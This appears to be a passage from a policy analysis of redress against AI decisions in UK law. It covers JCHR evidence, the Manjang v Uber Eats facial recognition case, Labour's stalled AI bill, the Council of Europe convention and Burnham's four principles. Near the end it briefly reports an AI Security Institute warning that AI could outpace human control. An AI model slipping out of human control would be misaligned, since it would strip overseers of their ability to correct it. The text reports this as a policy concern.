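Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the JCHR, compared AI to medicines, which can do great good and great damage. She said no developed country would leave medicines without a dedicated regulator. Breeze replied that AI might be more like electricity, a general-purpose technology that countries mostly leave to regulators in each sector. If the government created a coordinating body, he wanted it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise to Ofcom. Stephenson said the government should first fund existing regulators properly, including for joint work.

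These witnesses had a stake in the answer, since a new regulator could take over some of their work or compete with them for funding. But their argument has some merit, because a new regulator would have to learn about each sector from scratch.

The JCHR still recommended a single independent, statutory body to act as the central point of contact for concerns about AI. It would be able to set codes of practice and sanction wrongdoing, and high-risk systems would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy them. A single point of contact would be better for the rejected applicant than having to choose between the ICO, the EHRC and Acas, but a sanction on the company would not compensate her. In *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, Pi and Proctor argue that AI regulation in general concentrates on preventing harm and also needs effective ways to put it right. A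 new regulator would meet that criticism only if it could also decide individual complaints, or if the government created an ombudsman alongside it.

### Manjang v Uber Eats

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, began working for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. To get work through the app, he had to take selfies, which facial recognition software compared with his stored picture. In 2021 the company removed him from the platform, citing "continued mismatches" in his photos, according to his solicitors, Bates Wells.

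Manjang brought an employment tribunal claim in October 2021 for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation. He alleged that the software was worse at recognising Black people and so put him at a disadvantage. According to BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly* (2024), Uber Eats asked the tribunal in 2022 to strike out the claim, arguing that he had lost access because of human error, not the software, and that the error was unrelated to his race. The judge refused, and largely confirmed that decision in September 2023. *Uber Eats settles driver’s facial recognition discrimination claim* (Moss, 2024) notes that the case was then still at a preliminary stage.

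The tribunal had listed the final hearing for November 2024, but the parties settled in March 2024 for an undisclosed sum. The EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* records that the EHRC and the App Drivers and Couriers Union funded the case. Manjang had got his job back and was still working for Uber Eats when the case ended, according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*.

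The case gives defenders of existing law some support, because Manjang did not need an AI law. The Equality Act applied to a facial recognition check much as it would have applied to a manager who kept failing to recognise Black couriers, and his claim survived an attempt to throw it out. The claim also did not depend on whether the decision was solely automated. This helped him, because a claim under the data protection rules on automated decisions could have failed on that point alone. Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles driver’s biometric ID verification discrimination case* quotes a statement in which Uber maintained that its checks included "robust human review".

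Critics can point to how much help Manjang needed. Stephenson told the JCHR that he could not have afforded the case without the EHRC, and that he had found it very difficult to identify any way to resolve the problem other than going to court. The EHRC's budget allows it to do this for very few people. The case settled before any tribunal decided whether the software was worse at recognising Black couriers, so another courier with the same complaint would have to start again.

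The case gives less support to some of the critics' own proposals. Manjang already knew that software was checking his face, so he would have learned little from a duty to disclose the use of AI, unless it also covered the error rates for different groups. A duty on regulators to consider contestability would probably have changed nothing, because the EHRC was already paying for his claim. An ombudsman might have helped him most, especially if it could order Uber Eats to restore his account within weeks. But it would have needed the expertise and the legal power to examine the software, and the tribunal had still not reached that question after 29 months.

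## What happened after the 2024 change of government

Labour won the general election on 4 July 2024. The new government does not appear to have withdrawn or replaced the five principles, but it has not put them into law either. The contestability principle therefore seems to remain non-statutory, as it was in 2023, and Labour ministers have said little about it.

### The principle under Labour

After the election, the law firm Stephenson Harwood wrote in *AI regulation in the UK* that it was unclear how far the new government would follow the white paper's approach. The best evidence that the government does follow it is an answer Lord Leong gave on its behalf in the Lords on 22 January 2026. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, he said the government was empowering regulators to apply "cross-cutting principles such as safety,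 fairness and transparency". These are three of the five principles from 2023. His answer did not mention letting people challenge AI decisions, though "such as" allows for the other two principles, so he may not have meant to exclude contestability.

The government also wrote to 19 regulators that month. According to Hansard's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a technology minister, told the Lords that the government had asked the regulators for plans to enable safe AI-powered innovation. When the Conservative government asked regulators for their plans in 2024, it had also given them guidance on applying each principle. A regulator could answer the 2026 request, as Lloyd described it, without mentioning complaints. In the same debate Lord Markham, a Conservative, said he did not know whether the government meant to keep the existing framework. Lloyd defended regulation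 by sector but did not mention the 2023 principles.

Government departments get separate guidance from the Government Digital Service, which sets common standards and shares good practice through an AI playbook. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, described this work to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026, in evidence published as *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Dame Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked what powers the service had to enforce its standards across government. Narayan did not know, because another minister was responsible for the service, and he offered to write to the committee.

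### The duty and the private members' bills

The duty to have due regard never became law. In 2023, Allen & Overy's *UK AI regulation latest developments and future direction* described it as the most probable form of any future AI legislation, but the Conservatives left office without legislating for it. Labour then promised a different kind of law, and its ministers do not seem to have said whether they rejected the duty or just did not pursue it. In June 2026, Lord Harper, who had served in the government that wrote the white paper, was still asking for a short Act that would give existing regulators a duty to adopt the principles.

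Lord Holmes's private member's bill would have given the principles some legal force through its proposed AI Authority. Parkinson notes that Lord Holmes introduced the bill in 2023 and again in 2025. Neither version became law, as is usual for a private member's bill without government support.

Holmes has since concentrated on persuading ministers to bring in their own bill. In *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, Holmes (2026) complains that the present approach leaves some areas to regulators with no AI expertise and others with no competent regulator at all. In the June debate, his first example of harm was young people who are rejected for jobs by AI without their knowledge, and who would have "little, if any, redress" even if they knew. He listed transparency, accountability and accessibility among the principles he wanted in the new law, but not contestability or redress.

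### The AI law that Labour promised

Labour's 2024 manifesto pledged binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI models, according to IAPP's *King’s Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI*. The King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim on 17 July 2024, with a promise to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models" (quoted by Rijo). The speech named no AI bill, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*.

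Such a law would not have changed how people can challenge a decision, and neither would the binding measures the Conservatives sketched in February 2024.

In any case, the government did not introduce the law. On 29 April 2025 the science minister, Lord Vallance, told the Lords that the government remained committed to AI legislation and would launch a consultation later that year (Hansard, *Tuesday 29th April 2025*, 2025). By 17 November the government could not confirm the timing of any bill (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). In June 2026 the Labour peer Baroness Alexander was still asking when the consultation would begin.

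The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, did not mention AI, and the list of legislation in the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) includes no AI bill. For AI companies, the government proposed the Regulating for Growth Bill instead. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* explains that it would create statutory "sandboxes", in which businesses can test new products while some existing rules are temporarily relaxed.

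This could affect redress, depending on which rules the government relaxes. For example, if a company testing a recruitment tool did not have to offer human review, candidates in the test would lose their main way of contesting a rejection. Narayan had told the JCHR in February that he was considering human rights, workers' rights and intellectual property as possible red lines for a related scheme, the AI Growth Lab, which the government was still designing. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, feared that successful trials could lead ministers to disapply laws permanently.

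In June, several peers asked why the government had dropped its original plan. Lloyd answered that AI is a general-purpose technology and that regulators understand the risks in their own sectors, so the government preferred to regulate most AI at the point of use. This is more or less the white paper's argument. It is a reasonable case for leaving credit scoring to the financial regulator, but it does not explain why Labour gave up on rules for developers. As Lord Watson, a Labour peer, had said earlier in the debate, some serious risks arise during a model's development, before anyone uses it.

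Holmes then asked what happens in a domain with no competent regulator, and how a citizen who encounters AI in health, tax and education could expect a consistent approach. Lloyd replied that consistency is not always the most important aim, because regulators have different statutory objectives. She did not say what happens in areas such as recruitment, which have no specialist regulator.

### The Council of Europe convention

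The government did take on one international commitment that deals directly with redress when it signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in September 2024. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, is the human rights organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights.

Article 14 of the new convention requires countries to ensure accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations resulting from AI, to the extent that their international obligations already require remedies. If a system could significantly affect human rights, the people affected must be able to get enough information to contest decisions that it makes or "substantially" informs. They must also have an effective way to complain to the competent authorities.

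The convention's wording covers decisions that AI substantially informs, so it goes further than Article 22C of the UK GDPR, which covers only solely automated decisions. An employer could not avoid it by having a recruiter look at the software's score before rejecting someone. But the convention is about human rights, and an unfair rejection does not necessarily violate one. A candidate marked down because of her race would have a much better case than one marked down because of the font she used.

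The convention's reach into the private sector is also uncertain. It applies to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each country has to address the risks but has some choice about how. Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP on the JCHR, asked Narayan how the government would extend the convention's obligations to the whole private sector. Narayan said whether the government would do so was "still an open question".

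By signing the convention, the UK indicated that it intended to join, but the convention will not bind the UK until it ratifies, which it had not done when Rijo wrote in October 2026. Narayan told the committee that he saw no significant obstacles, because the convention largely asks countries to make sure AI complies with their existing human rights law, and he attributed the delay to the amount of work involved. Those two statements are in some tension, because if British law already provided the remedies that the convention requires, that part of the work should be short. Even after ratification, nobody could sue under the convention in a British court unless Parliament changed domestic law.

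### The minister's evidence on redress

Narayan gave his evidence before Andy Burnham became prime minister. It was the fullest account a Labour minister gave that year of how people are meant to get redress, and was more cautious than his earlier statements. In a written answer of 24 December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), he had said that if AI systems break existing rules, "enforcement and mechanisms for redress will apply".

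Two months later Lord Murray of Blidworth asked Narayan whether the UK's arrangements for redress were sufficient. Narayan listed claims in contract and tort, complaints to the ICO, reports to online platforms and employment law, and admitted that some of these work much better than others. Murray then asked whether they could deal with harm on a massive scale. Narayan said he worried that automation would help offenders faster than it helped enforcers, and called this "an ongoing area of concern". When Murray suggested that the warning light on the ministerial dashboard was yellow, Narayan said the government needed to keep a very close eye on the question.

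Baroness Chakrabarti asked why the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 had removed most of the restrictions on automated decisions. Narayan said that it had not removed any rights, because people can still contest such decisions and obtain human intervention. The Act did keep those safeguards, but it removed the old right to avoid most automated decisions.

Murray asked how anyone monitors whether organisations provide the safeguards, and what people can do if they don't. Narayan said this was outside his area and promised to reply in writing. People can complain to the organisation and then to the ICO. The question about monitoring is more awkward for the government, because it relies on these safeguards whenever critics say the law is too weak.

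Onwurah asked whether the government had completed an analysis of gaps in AI regulation, which a Commons committee had requested in 2023. The white paper had also planned for a central team to look for gaps. Narayan said he had not seen such an analysis. He said the government looked for gaps one harm at a time, and that it had found some AI chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act and had sought powers to bring them in. He could not say whether regulators outside his department had reviewed their own rules.

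Looking for harms one at a time works best when the harm is visible. Grieving parents can tell a minister what a chatbot said to their child, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that software was involved. Murray gave the example of a Department for Work and Pensions algorithm for spotting possible benefit fraud, which had produced discriminatory outcomes. He said the problem came to the government's attention in 2024 because campaign groups challenged it. Narayan could not remember whether the system was AI or a simpler statistical model, though the distinction would have made little difference to the claimants.

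### Burnham's four principles

By September 2026 Burnham was prime minister, and the government had begun to sound less sure of the existing framework. According to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026), a spokesperson said the government should not assume that the framework "will always be sufficient as AI capabilities develop". In a letter of 23 September, Narayan (2026) told the Commons business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Both statements were mainly about advanced AI.

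The JCHR's report of 14 September called for an AI bill and a single regulator, and the government replied on 20 November. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) covers the reply in one sentence, which says the government emphasised the continuing role of existing specialist regulators. That suggests the government did not accept the case for a single regulator. The article does not report any answer on redress.

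Ten days later Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Burnham read from a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. In it, the institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

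He then put forward four principles: control, transparency, independent verification and "AI for good". They overlap only partly with the 2023 five.

| Subject | White paper, March 2023 | Burnham, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and control | AI works reliably and securely | AI does what people want, and they can intervene when it goes wrong |
| Transparency | The relevant people can find out when, why and how an organisation uses AI | Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly |
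| Fairness | AI does not discriminate unfairly or undermine legal rights | No equivalent |
| Oversight | Organisations oversee the AI they supply or use | Independent experts check developers, perhaps from inside the labs |
| Challenge and remedy | People can contest harmful decisions and outcomes | No equivalent |
| Benefits | No separate principle | Society gets the most benefit, and powerful models stay away from bad actors |

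All four concern whether humans can keep control of very advanced AI, not individual redress. A program that sorts job applications can be fully under its owner's control and still reject the wrong people. Both the 2023 principles and Burnham's include "transparency", but for different purposes. The 2023 version might help a candidate discover that software had rejected her, while under Burnham's, governments and the public would learn what developers know about the dangers of their models.

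Burnham did not present the four as a replacement for the five. He wanted them to start an international conversation before the UK takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027. He hopes its members will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit that November. A regulator could support all of this and still apply the contestability principle. However, Burnham has set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and it may have little time for complaints about recruitment software if its members are worried about losing control of AI altogether.

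### Reasons for waiting, and the objections

Business Quarter reports that Burnham, when asked about a dedicated AI bill, indicated that common international principles should come first. The government has set no timetable for a bill, though Burnham accepted that governments might have to introduce some safeguards before the 2027 summit.

This order makes some sense for advanced models, because the few companies that build them operate in many countries and Britain alone has limited influence over them. It makes much less sense for redress. The retailer that rejected the job applicant is in Britain and already has to obey British data protection and equality law, and the government does not need the agreement of the other G20 members to give the applicant an ombudsman. The government has also signed an international agreement that covers remedies, which it could ratify while it negotiates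 the new one.

Some of the other reasons for waiting are better. Lord Young of Acton argued in the June debate that heavier regulation would favour large companies, which can afford compliance departments, over new competitors. The ICO has also yet to publish its guidance and code on automated decisions, which might settle some of the practical questions without an Act. But the guidance and code can only explain and apply existing law, so they could not create an ombudsman or extend Article 22C to decisions with meaningful human involvement.

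Ten campaigners and experts, from groups including Big Brother Watch, JUSTICE and the Public Law Project, set out their objections in a letter to Burnham on 17 November, published in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). They noted that the JCHR had treated the right to an effective remedy as one of three fundamental principles, alongside equality and privacy. They also complained that the government had missed its 14 November deadline for replying to the committee, and feared that its approach "systematically overlooks the human rights implications of AI technologies". The government replied to the committee three days after the letter, so the letter was out of date on that point when Open Rights Group republished it on 1 December.

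Their demands do not depend on that complaint. They want an AI bill that places obligations on everyone in the AI life cycle, bans uses incompatible with human rights, guarantees an independent oversight body, ratifies the Framework Convention and contains no exemptions that would weaken people's rights. Ratification is the demand most relevant to redress, because of Article 14. They do not ask for an ombudsman or a new right to compensation, so even if the government met all five demands, the rejected applicant might still have to go to court or a tribunal to be compensated for her loss.
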